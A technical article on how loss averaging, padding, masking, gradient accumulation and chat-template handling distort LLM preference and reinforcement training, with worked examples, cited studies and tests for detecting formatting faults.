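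The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts are selected. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model of this kind to work at a command line, sometimes for 300 turns or more. They kept the sampled tokens and reused the sampler's choice of experts in training. Together, the two measures reduced the gap in log-probabilities between sampler and trainer from 0.021 to 0.013. Yang and colleagues treat them as separate conditions because neither fixes the problem the other addresses.

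When the tokens match, importance sampling can correct much of the mismatch. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.4, the trainer weights that token's contribution by 0.8. A few tokens with sharply different probabilities can get very large weights, so most systems cap the weights. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower cap for tokens the model is more confident about, since the same numerical error should change their probabilities less. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections compared.

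The best correction also depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, passed token IDs to the trainer in all their runs, which ruled out re-encoding as a cause. One correction, which subtracts the average bias at each position, gave 46.5% accuracy on a number puzzle when the sampler used low-precision arithmetic, the same as training without a mismatch, but only 12.2% when the sampler used outdated weights. Low-precision arithmetic causes a roughly constant error, whereas the gap from outdated weights grows with every update.

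## Averaging the loss over responses of unequal length

The trainer computes a loss at every position of a rectangular array and must reduce these losses to one number. It applies a loss mask to exclude the prompt, padding and any tool output, then sums the remaining losses and divides the total. The choice of divisor determines how much a long response counts compared with a short one.

### Three divisors

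Let G be the number of responses, |yᵢ| the length of response i, and ℓᵢₜ the loss at its token t. Per-response averaging, all-token averaging and a fixed divisor C give

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \qquad\quad \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \qquad\quad \frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

Suppose the policy writes two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1. The table shows how strongly training pushes against each token and each whole answer, with C set to a length limit of 2,000. It leaves out the division by G, which affects both answers equally.

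| Divisor | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response's length | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 and −1 |
| All real tokens | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 and −0.91 |
| Fixed, 2,000 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 and −0.5 |

All-token averaging and the fixed divisor both give every token in the two answers the same weight, but under all-token averaging that weight depends on the total number of tokens in the batch. Adding a third answer of 8,900 tokens would cut each token's weight from 1/1,100 to 1/10,000 under all-token averaging and leave it unchanged under the fixed divisor.

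### Why per-response averaging can favour long wrong answers

Suppose two wrong answers are identical for 99 tokens. One then ends with an EOS token, while the other continues with "Wait" and another 900 tokens. Neither answer is better, so training should not favor either one. But per-response averaging gives the EOS token a weight of −0.01 and "Wait" a weight of −0.001. If the policy samples both equally often, it learns to continue instead of stopping.

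For correct answers the signs flip, and the policy learns to stop early. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described both effects in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and suggested that the bias partly explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote longer and longer responses during training. Many people had taken this trend as a sign of growing reasoning ability.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides the loss by a constant. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length either, but all five open-source PPO programs they inspected, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, did. They suspect developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every row has the same length, so the division only rescales the loss.

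Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, but only the GRPO responses kept growing after the rise in reward slowed. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the length divisor.

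According to *DAPO*, per-response averaging makes the policy learn too little from good long answers and hardly penalizes long answers full of gibberish or repetition. Switching to all-token averaging raised its AIME 2024 score from 41% to 42%, a gain smaller than the sampling noise in such a comparison (about 1.7 points). The paper emphasizes that the switch made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

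### Later replies

All-token averaging has its own bias. GRPO centres the advantages within each group of responses so that the positive and negative ones balance. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 500 tokens each, with an advantage of 1, and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, with an advantage of −1. Per-response averaging gives the correct and wrong answers equal weight, but all-token averaging gives the wrong answers two thirds of the weight.

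In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods with everything else held constant. They also tested a compromise that averages the loss over all tokens in the correct answers and, separately, over all tokens in the wrong ones, then weights each average by its number of answers. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the end.

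| Model and training data | Per-response | All-token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8; 34.5 | 36.0; 33.6 | 36.3; 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1; 31.7 | 35.4; 32.9 | 34.2; 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5; 44.8 | 48.8; 43.6 | 49.3; 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1; 46.1 | 48.4; 43.5 | 48.8; 46.4 |

The best scores reached during training with per-response and all-token averaging differed by 0.2 to 1.3 points. At the end of training, per-response averaging was ahead in three of the four settings, by up to 2.7 points. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that all-token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses vary more in length, and that per-response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers are much longer than its correct ones. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because one result for each model contradicts it and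 the table gives no error ranges. The balanced method finished first in three settings and a close second in the fourth.

Other researchers disagree about how much the bias in GRPO matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "not very significant", because the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct ones are longer than wrong ones, so the policy can't gain reward through length alone.

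*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a Qwen3-1.7B-Base model trained with per-response averaging tended to give longer answers when it was wrong. The bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe would produce this pattern, but so would hard questions that lead to long, failed attempts.

The direction also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, so per-response averaging pushed it towards listing fewer objects. *EviRover* (2026) warns that a few very long runs can dominate all-token averaging in agent training. If nine runs have 1,000 tokens each and a tenth has 30,000, the tenth contains 77% of the tokens.

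*What Broke & Why* says that all-token averaging rewards length regardless of correctness, and recommends suspecting the averaging rule when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. Given the earlier papers, longer responses alone aren't enough to tell which averaging rule is at fault.

An experimenter can check whether the averaging rule matters by repeating a comparison with another divisor. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which studied what correct and wrong answers each contribute to training, repeated its experiments with the method of Liu, Chen and colleagues and found the same performance trends.

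### What length-based weights cannot achieve

An averaging rule can weight every token equally or every response equally, but it can't do both unless all responses are the same length. Ding and colleagues (2026) examined a related conflict in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, describes their subject as whether a correct gradient is compatible with neutrality towards length. The answer depends on the class of policies, and Ding and colleagues make explicit assumptions about what a policy can represent.

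The fixed divisor keeps the gradient correct but gives long responses more weight. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proves a similar limit for methods that combine separate scores for each token. No set of non-negative weights can both stop small errors from adding up and preserve the score of a single decisive token at every length. If every token's score in a 1,000-token response is 0.01 too high, the sum is off by 10 and the average by only 0.01. But if one decisive token has a score of 5 and the rest have 0, the sum is 5 and the average is only 0.005.

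A biased gradient can still improve the model, so Schwab asked when dividing by length makes it worse. In one example, a policy chooses among three outcomes:

| Outcome | Steps | Probability | Reward minus average | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.009 |
| Short success | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Long success | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

After the division, the short success has by far the largest value. Its probability rises, and the long success's probability falls. But the long success loses more than the short one gains, and the difference goes to the failure, so the success rate falls.

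Dividing the loss by response length may lower the reward only temporarily. In a simulated task built to produce this effect, the average reward started at 0.855. After 512 sampled runs, it had fallen by 0.004 with the division and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 runs, it had reached 0.971 with the division and 0.955 without it. Someone comparing two averaging rules in a short test could therefore choose the one that does worse in the end.

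### The gradient accumulation fault

If a batch doesn't fit in memory, a program can split it into micro-batches, compute a gradient for each and add up the gradients before changing the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

Suppose one micro-batch has 100 real tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with a mean loss of 1.0. Many programs averaged the two means:

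$$\frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{100 \times 2.0 + 900 \times 1.0}{1{,}000} = 1.1$$

Averaging the micro-batch means gives each token in the small micro-batch nine times the weight of a token in the large one, so a text's weight depends on which other texts share its micro-batch.

In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) describe the repair they made in Unsloth, their training library. They credit a developer named Zhaofeng with finding the fault in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. They trained with 16 texts per update, split into micro-batches of different sizes, and the reported loss was always higher with more accumulation steps. Adding the gradients in 32-bit precision, to address rounding as a suspected cause, didn't help. When they removed the division by token count, the loss curves matched, which identified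 the divisor as the cause.

The fix is to count the real tokens in all the micro-batches first, then divide each summed loss by that total. Before the fix, the trained LoRA weights were a distance of 0.0196 to 0.0286 from those of a run without gradient accumulation, and the distance grew with the number of steps. The Hans report that the fix reduced this distance more than tenfold. They did not measure whether the incorrect averaging had made the finished models worse.

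Their proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss. If the 100 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 900 tokens had a mean loss of 2.0, the faulty average would still be 1.5, lower than the correct 1.9.

Unsloth's developers helped Hugging Face correct its trainers within days. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the trainer now passes the loss function a count of prediction targets across all micro-batches. If a custom loss function doesn't accept this count, the trainer still divides by the number of accumulation steps, so the error can return. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* describes the same error between processors, where the software gives equal weight to gradients from a processor with 900 real tokens and one with 100.

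Averaging the loss over micro-batches with different numbers of tokens can give the wrong result for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with all-token averaging, because both average over tokens. Reward models and standard DPO have one loss per pair, so averaging over micro-batches with equal numbers of pairs gives the correct result. The same holds for GRPO with per-response averaging or a fixed divisor if each micro-batch has the same number of responses.

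### Summed and averaged log-probabilities in DPO

DPO also requires choosing a divisor for the log-probability of each response in a pair. Its derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 relative to the reference model, the total rises by 1 for a 100-token response and by 10 for a 1,000-token response. The implicit reward can therefore grow with length even if every token's log-probability changes by the same amount.

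Hugging Face's DPO program uses the sum by default and offers an option, `sigmoid_norm`, that divides by the number of unmasked tokens. In the earlier example, the policy had raised the sum for "No." (three tokens) by 1 and lowered the sum for "Yes, very." (five tokens) by 3. With β at 0.1, the two versions give

$$0.1\,(1 + 3) = 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{3}{5}\right) \approx 0.09$$

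The loss is 0.51 with sums and 0.65 with averages. For responses of several hundred tokens, the margin would shrink by a factor of several hundred, so a β chosen for sums is far too small for averages. This may explain why adding length normalization to the DPO variant in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that the change in effect reduces β. Comparing sums with averages therefore requires tuning β separately for each.

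Correcting for length in the loss may not remove length's influence on the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that outputs became shorter under DPO with an explicit length penalty, but in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implicit reward among the policy's own responses.

### Filler tokens in the sum

The row for "No." ends with two filler tokens. If the loss mask wrongly includes them, the response's log-probability has five terms instead of three. The extra terms can be large negative numbers, because a model that never learnt to write filler gives it a tiny probability.

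If DPO's loss mistakenly counts padding tokens, the error doesn't show at the first step, because the log-ratio is still 0. Suppose the chosen response is shorter and has two padding tokens, the rejected response has none, and β is 0.1. The policy and the reference model both start at a log-probability of −12 per padding token, and training raises the policy's to −7. This adds 10 to the chosen response's log-ratio and 1.0 to the margin, and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, although the policy has learnt only to predict padding. If the rejected response is the shorter one, training can widen the margin by making padding less likely. The number of padding tokens depends on the longest row in the batch, so the same pair can give a different loss each time it appears.

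SimPO, which has no reference model, would compute the wrong average log-probability from the start. If three real tokens average −1 and two filler tokens total −24, including the filler changes the average from −1 to (−3 − 24)/5 = −5.4.

In reinforcement learning, the same mistake distorts the drift penalty, which sums log π − log π_ref over the response. Suppose the policy gives each filler token a log-probability of −9 and the reference model gives it −12. Twenty filler tokens then add 60 to the sum, and with β at 0.05 the response loses 3 points of reward. A response 20 tokens longer has no filler and doesn't incur this loss, so the policy learns to avoid short answers. If the policy gives filler a lower probability than the reference model does, filler adds reward and the policy learns to favour short answers instead.

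### The misplaced reward in DeepSpeed-Chat

A loss mask can also hide a position that holds something important. CZH-THU, in *Compute_rewards in PPO*, reported such a fault in DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's example program for PPO. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so position numbers and token numbers differ by one. In CZH-THU's example, the response consists of tokens 103, 104 and 105, and its reward is 2.5. The program printed these values, rounded here:

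```
token being predicted    103     104     105    filler
loss mask                  1       1       1       0
reward                 0.001   0.000   0.004   2.504
advantage              1.495   1.176   0.948   0.704
```

The program adds the reward one position too late, where the model predicts a padding token, and the mask excludes that position from the policy's loss. CZH-THU concluded that the most important reward is never used in training.

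The printed advantages don't support that conclusion. PPO passes later rewards back to earlier tokens before it applies the mask, so the reward of 2.5 has already raised the advantages of the three real tokens. The numbers fit a program that multiplies the advantage by about 0.94 for each step back. Without the reward, token 105's advantage would be about −1.40 instead of 0.95. If the reward were on token 105 with nothing after it, the three advantages would be 1.545, 1.229 and 1.004, so the misplacement lowers them by only 3 to 6%. The masked entry also includes a drift term of 0.004 for predicting filler, which is a harmless instance of the error described above.

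The issue, number 996 in the DeepSpeedExamples repository, shows no assignee, linked fix or reply from a maintainer, so the report remains unconfirmed.

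## Testing whether formatting has changed a result

A developer can find most formatting faults without training a model. The six tests below range from a few minutes of reading to weeks of computing. They are best run in this order, because a fault visible in a printout would also spoil every later test. The tolerances are working rules, not an agreed standard.

| Test | Expected result | Tolerance | What a failure suggests |
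|---|---|---|---|
| Print tokens and masks | One BOS token, one end marker per turn, loss only on the response and its end marker | None | Wrong template, tokenizer setting or loss mask |
| Score one text in several layouts | Same score | Almost none in 32-bit; in 16-bit, under 0.5% of rankings change | Wrong mask, positions or reward token |
| Decode and re-encode rollouts | Same text, nearly the same tokens | No changed text; under 0.1% of tokens | Rewritten tool calls or history, if the text changes |
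| Count damaged pairs | No identical rows; missing EOS tokens balanced between the two sides | No new identical rows; under half a point from balance | Length limit too low, or wrong side cut |
| Compare one update | No difference on a repeat; almost none for equivalent formats | Exactly zero on a repeat | Format reaches the gradient |
| Train in pairs | Average difference near zero | An interval narrower than the smallest effect that matters | Format changes the finished model |

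### Reading the tokens

The printout should show the rows as the model receives them, after truncation and padding, with each token's ID, text, attention mask, position and loss mask. The IDs are needed because decoding often removes special tokens. In the example "Is ice hot?", each row should contain one BOS token, two markers that open a turn and two that close one. The loss mask should add up to 3 for the response "No." and 5 for "Yes, very.".

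A few random examples can miss the unusual ones, so it is better to choose the shortest and longest rows, one row over the length limit, a conversation with several turns, and one with an empty message.

Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documents two functions that help check formatting. One visualizes which tokens the model can attend to, and the other marks special tokens with a 1. The second identifies special tokens by ID, so if EOS is also used for padding, it marks the padding too. The Llama tokenizer, also documented there, adds a BOS token but no EOS token by default, so text tokenized without a template has no end marker.

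All the lists for a row must also have the same length. The example code in verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, the manual for a reinforcement learning library, would fail this check if run as printed. After each new message, it extends the loss mask by the length of the whole token list instead of the length of the new part. Messages of 5 and 7 tokens would give a list of 12 tokens and a mask of length 17.

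### Scoring one text in several layouts

This test scores the same few hundred responses individually with no padding, with left padding and with right padding, and then in batches. If only the left-padded scores change, the likely causes are a missing attention mask, wrong position numbers or a faulty rule for finding the last real token.

Running a padded row alone separates the effect of padding from that of other rows in the batch. atbolsh used this control on Gemma 4. In a batch of two, the row with seven filler tokens failed, while the unpadded row stayed within normal rounding. The padded row failed in the same way when run alone, so batching was not the cause.

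The test also needs to cover many padded lengths. The Gemma fault affects one length in 32, so a test at five random lengths would miss it about 85% of the time. A sweep over 32 consecutive lengths would always include an affected length.

Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic helps to distinguish rounding from a fault. Differences caused by rounding should nearly disappear, because the format has 16 more bits of precision than bf16, while those caused by an error in the mask or the reward position remain. With a correct set-up, the results can nearly agree. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of padding layouts, for example, the average score differed by about 0.0005.

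### How many rankings a score change can flip

Whether a score difference matters depends on how many pairs have a margin close to zero. Let m be a pair's margin and e the change in that margin under another layout. The ranking flips only when m lies between 0 and −e, an interval of width |e|.

When e is small compared with the spread of margins, their density f is nearly constant across that interval. The chance of a flip is then the density at zero times the width. Averaging over the noise, and assuming that it doesn't depend on the margin, gives

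$$P(\text{flip}) \approx f(0)\,\mathbb{E}|e|$$

For margins that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the density at zero is

$$f(0) = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/(2s^2)}$$

If the noise in the margin is also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average absolute size is about 0.04. Two reward models with different margins would then have these flip rates:

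| Mean margin | Standard deviation | Density at zero | Rankings flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3 | 0.091 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.397 | 1.6% |

The mean of 2.6 matches the strong reward model that Interconnects tested. The standard deviation of 3 is an assumption, because Interconnects gives the spread of the preferred and rejected scores but not of the margin. The model's accuracy of about 76% suggests a standard deviation nearer 3.7, which would change the flip rate only slightly.

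In a test set of 1,000 pairs, these rates mean about 4 and 16 flips. Some flips turn errors into correct rankings and others do the reverse, so the net change would typically be about 2 pairs at the lower rate and 4 at the higher. Total accuracy hides most of the flips, so a developer should compare the rankings pair by pair.

A change that always favours the same side affects accuracy more, because its effects on different pairs don't cancel out. If a fault lowers every preferred response's score by 0.05 and doesn't change the rejected responses' scores, accuracy falls by about 0.5 points for the first model and 2 points for the second.

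The formula can also show that noise is a poor explanation. Interconnects' strong model gained 11 correct pairs out of 985 when the batch size rose from 1 to 20. That would require average noise of at least 0.12 even if every flip had been a gain, and considerably more if some were losses. A more likely explanation is a cluster of pairs at or very near a tie, which a normal curve doesn't describe.

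### Re-encoding rollouts and counting damaged pairs

The re-encoding test decodes each stored rollout, tokenizes the text again and compares the two token lists. The developer should turn off the option that tidies spaces during decoding, because it can change the text. Dong and Qin also excluded rollouts cut off partway through a multi-byte character, and rollouts in which the policy had spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens.

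The second group, where the policy spells out a special token as ordinary text, is worth counting separately in a working system. A tokenizer may convert that text into the real special token, so the trainer would receive a turn marker that the policy never sampled.

In Dong and Qin's audit, at most 0.08% of tokens changed. A much higher rate suggests a cause other than non-unique tokenization. For agents, the comparison has to include the whole conversation, since parsers and templates can alter earlier turns.

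For stored preference pairs, it is useful to count the rows cut by the length limit, the rows without an EOS token, and the pairs whose two rows are identical. Counting identical pairs before truncation as well shows which were already identical in the dataset.

The missing EOS tokens need separate totals for each side. Suppose that in N pairs, A have lost the EOS token only from the rejected response and B only from the preferred one. A rule that prefers whichever response still has its EOS token, and guesses otherwise, would have an accuracy of

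$$50\% + \frac{A-B}{2N}$$

With 10,000 pairs, A = 600 and B = 200, the rule's accuracy is 52%, two points above chance. It is right on 75% of the 800 affected pairs, so a reward model can lower its training loss by learning it.

### What a single update can show

Testing one update requires four gradients from the same checkpoint: one for a batch in the first format, one for the same batch in the second format, one for different data in the first format, and a repeat of the first. The repeat should match the first gradient exactly, as it did in all 17 runs that Dong and Qin checked. If it doesn't, the training code has some other source of variation, such as dropout, that the developer must remove before comparing formats.

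The third gradient sets the scale for Dong and Qin's ratio R, which is 1 when changing the format moves the update as far as changing the data does. R should be close to zero for two padding layouts that should be equivalent, but it won't be for two templates, because the model receives different text.

Plain gradients are better for this test than complete optimizer steps. AdamW, the usual optimizer, moves each parameter by roughly the same amount on its first step, whatever the size of the gradient. If rounding flips the sign of a tiny gradient, that parameter takes a full step in the opposite direction. This can exaggerate a small difference, as it did in Dong and Qin's experiments.

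In reinforcement learning, the batch must also contain groups whose responses receive different rewards. If all the responses in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and no format can change the update.

By repeating the test on many batches, a developer can estimate whether the differences would add up. If d is the typical length of the difference and ρ is its average alignment between batches, the sum over N batches has a squared length of

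$$N d^2\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

The shared direction outweighs the random part once the number of batches, N, exceeds 1 + 1/ρ. In Dong and Qin's experiments, that takes about 8 batches when a third of the tokens are split and about 40 when 3% are split, provided the direction persists as the model changes.

A developer can therefore use a single-update test instead of full training to check whether two formats are equivalent to the trainer. The test can also help them choose which differences to study further. It can't show whether the finished model would be better or worse, and nobody has yet tested whether a larger R predicts a larger loss of accuracy.

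### Why paired training needs many runs

Full training answers the question directly, but two runs can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to format. Each pair should therefore share its seed, data and data order, so that only the format differs. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ, the number of pairs needed to detect an average effect of δ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

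The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 1.6 points, the average in Dong and Qin's main comparison, would take about 300 pairs, or 600 training runs, given the standard deviation of 9.9 points from their control pairs.

That figure is probably too high for a well-matched experiment. Data order differed within the control pairs but was the same within each of the 18 pairs in the main comparison. The 95% interval for those 18 pairs is five points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.4 points.

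| Standard deviation | Pairs for 1 point | Pairs for 1.6 points | Pairs for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 points | 770 | 300 | 31 |
| 5.4 points | 230 | 90 | 9 |

The formula's results are slightly too optimistic for the smallest numbers. Matching the data order would help less when the policy samples new rollouts during training, because the two runs soon train on different text.

A larger test set may reduce the spread with less compute than additional training. Dong and Qin tested each model on 200 problems, so the choice of problems gave each accuracy a standard error of up to 3.5 points. Using all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set would lower that maximum to 1.4 points. Testing both models on the same problems already cancels some of this error.

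Dong and Qin chose 18 pairs in advance to detect a gap of five points, based on the spread in 28 earlier runs. With the spread they observed, 18 pairs had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.6 points, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence against a one-point effect.

They also decided in advance how to interpret the interval. If it was entirely above zero, they would conclude that re-encoding lowers accuracy; if it was entirely below zero, that re-encoding raises it; and otherwise, that the result was inconclusive. This is a good precaution with noisy results, but the rule for excluding pairs must not depend on how one of the two models performed.

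### Conformance checks

Several projects have automated parts of this procedure. For example, before the first multi-turn rollout, verl replays a few fixed conversations and checks that the tokens at the boundaries between turns match those the chat template produces. A mismatch stops the run by default. Developers can choose to get only a warning when the difference is just spaces or line breaks, but even a missing line break can matter if the model trains without it and its input contains one in use.

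Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), a library that replaces chat templates with ordinary Python code, adds a round-trip test. It renders a conversation to tokens, extracts the assistant's message, parses it and checks that the result is equivalent to the original. This can expose errors that are easy to miss in a printout, such as a parser that reads "false" as a Boolean and later writes it back as "False". According to the library's PyPI page, its developers had a bug in how they handled line breaks around the marker that closes the model's reasoning.

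chat-bricks' *Verification & correctness* describes tests that compare a library's output with official templates byte by byte, across conversations with and without system messages, tools and multiple turns. It also compares the token numbers. The test command that it recommends to contributors skips Llama and Kimi, so a pass says nothing about those models.

Some checks can be run without a model. *Tool-calling compatibility* tests whether templates preserve function names, arguments and tool responses. In August 2026, it found nine failures of required behaviour across the 18 templates it could load.

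All these comparisons depend on a correct reference, which for a model like RLHFlow's is not the official template.

Companies that host the same model weights can get different results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on a fixed set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the model running on vLLM produced 218.

To locate the fault, the developer rendered the prompts separately and sent the finished text to vLLM. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the fault lay in how vLLM applied the template. It was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the tokenizer accepted the relevant setting without listing it by name. In addition, vLLM turned empty messages into a list, which the template wrote into the prompt as text.

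After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Over 300 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service restricts sampling to prevent this, so formatting errors did not cause all of the remaining gap. The case is still a rare measurement of how much harm template faults can do in use, although it combines several repairs and concerns tool calls, not preference training.

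EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages the same kind of test, comparing each provider's tool calls and reasons for stopping with Moonshot's. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader suite. It first checks that a provider enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the reported anomalies. It then runs a five-minute image test, a harder image test, long mathematics problems, tool calls and a coding test. The mathematics problems are meant to expose faults that don't show up in short answers, such as errors in the model's stored intermediate results. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

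### Sensitivity to wording

Reward models can also be sensitive to the text itself. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking intact. Some changes were small, such as adding spaces around punctuation or replacing letters with identical-looking characters. Others were adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program.

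Tests of ten leading reward models showed large losses of accuracy when the examples were changed, in many cases to below the level of guessing. Among the seven models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original examples lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes altered the scores considerably even when the rankings stayed the same, which could matter in reinforcement learning.

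A reward model can learn a visible formatting cue. In RewardBench's mathematics examples, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

They then trained a reward model with a penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the changes, compared with a model trained normally:

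| Examples | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6; 78.3 | 90.5; 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6; 54.1 | 66.4; 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6; 75.3 | 78.9; 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6; 65.9 | 84.9; 69.1 |

The penalty reduced every loss, but it also lowered accuracy on the original examples. The normally trained model still scored higher on safety, even after the changes. When a judge model compared outputs, it preferred those chosen with the more robust reward model, or produced by models trained with it, in up to 59% of cases.

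*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeated the tests on its own reward models but used GPT-4o for paraphrasing, whereas Wu and colleagues used a Llama model, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use "robustness" differently, to mean how well a reward model ranks responses to new prompts or from new models.

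The instruction around a response can matter as much as the response's wording. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on a set of ethical comparisons under two prompt templates. The models scored 0.417 to 0.585 with a template that asked the same yes-or-no question every time, and 0.693 to 0.787 with an instruction that suited the task.

None of these results measures token handling on its own, because changing the wording also changes the tokens and often how many there are. Added text can push a row over the length limit, and a truncation fault would then look like sensitivity to wording. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of how instructions about output format affect benchmark scores, padded its prompts to a fixed number of characters and recorded each prompt's token count. It also found that much of the difference in accuracy came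 from whether the grading program could read the answer.

To separate the effects of wording and layout, a developer can score each wording in several layouts. Suppose a response scores 2.10 alone and 2.13 in a padded batch, and its paraphrase scores 1.20 alone and 1.22 in the batch. The layout changes the score by 0.02 or 0.03 and the wording changes it by about 0.9, so the reward model is sensitive to wording and the token handling is probably sound. If the original response had instead scored 2.10 alone and 1.20 in the batch, the token handling would be at fault, because the text was the same both times.

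## Recording and controlling formatting in alignment experiments

A comparison can be unfair even when the code is correct. In alignment experiments, researchers usually compare two or more arms, such as models trained on different data, and attribute the difference between them to whatever they varied. A formatting confound is a choice about how the program converts text to tokens, or how it counts them, that changes the measured outcome and affects some arms more than others. The arms may have different settings, or they may share a setting that alters more of the data in one arm than in another.

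### Different settings and unequal effects

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, asked whether the best learning rate and β for one preference dataset also suit another. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO on two datasets, Dolci-Instruct-DPO and UltraFeedback. For the smallest model, the setting chosen on Dolci was also the best of those tested on UltraFeedback, but for the two largest models it was the worst.

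The Dolci and UltraFeedback runs differed in length limits and number of training steps as well as data. The Dolci runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, with at most 512 for the prompt, and lasted about 2,031 steps. The UltraFeedback runs had a limit of 2,048 tokens, with at most 1,024 for the prompt, and lasted about 469 steps. Retuning for each new dataset is still sensible advice, but because of these differences, the experiment cannot show that the preferences themselves caused the reversal. The paper's limitations section notes that one pair of datasets is little evidence, but does not mention the length limits.

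*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a reinforcement learning run in mathematics that improved after the developers raised the response limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and stopped masking the loss of truncated responses. They made both changes at the same time, along with minor fixes to the loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

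A shared token limit can also favour one arm of an experiment. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method that tends to produce shorter reasoning. Both had a limit of 4,096 tokens. SDPO scored higher in training at first, probably because more of its responses finished within the limit. GRPO later caught up in training and did better on two mathematics tests, so a researcher who had stopped early would have picked the weaker method.

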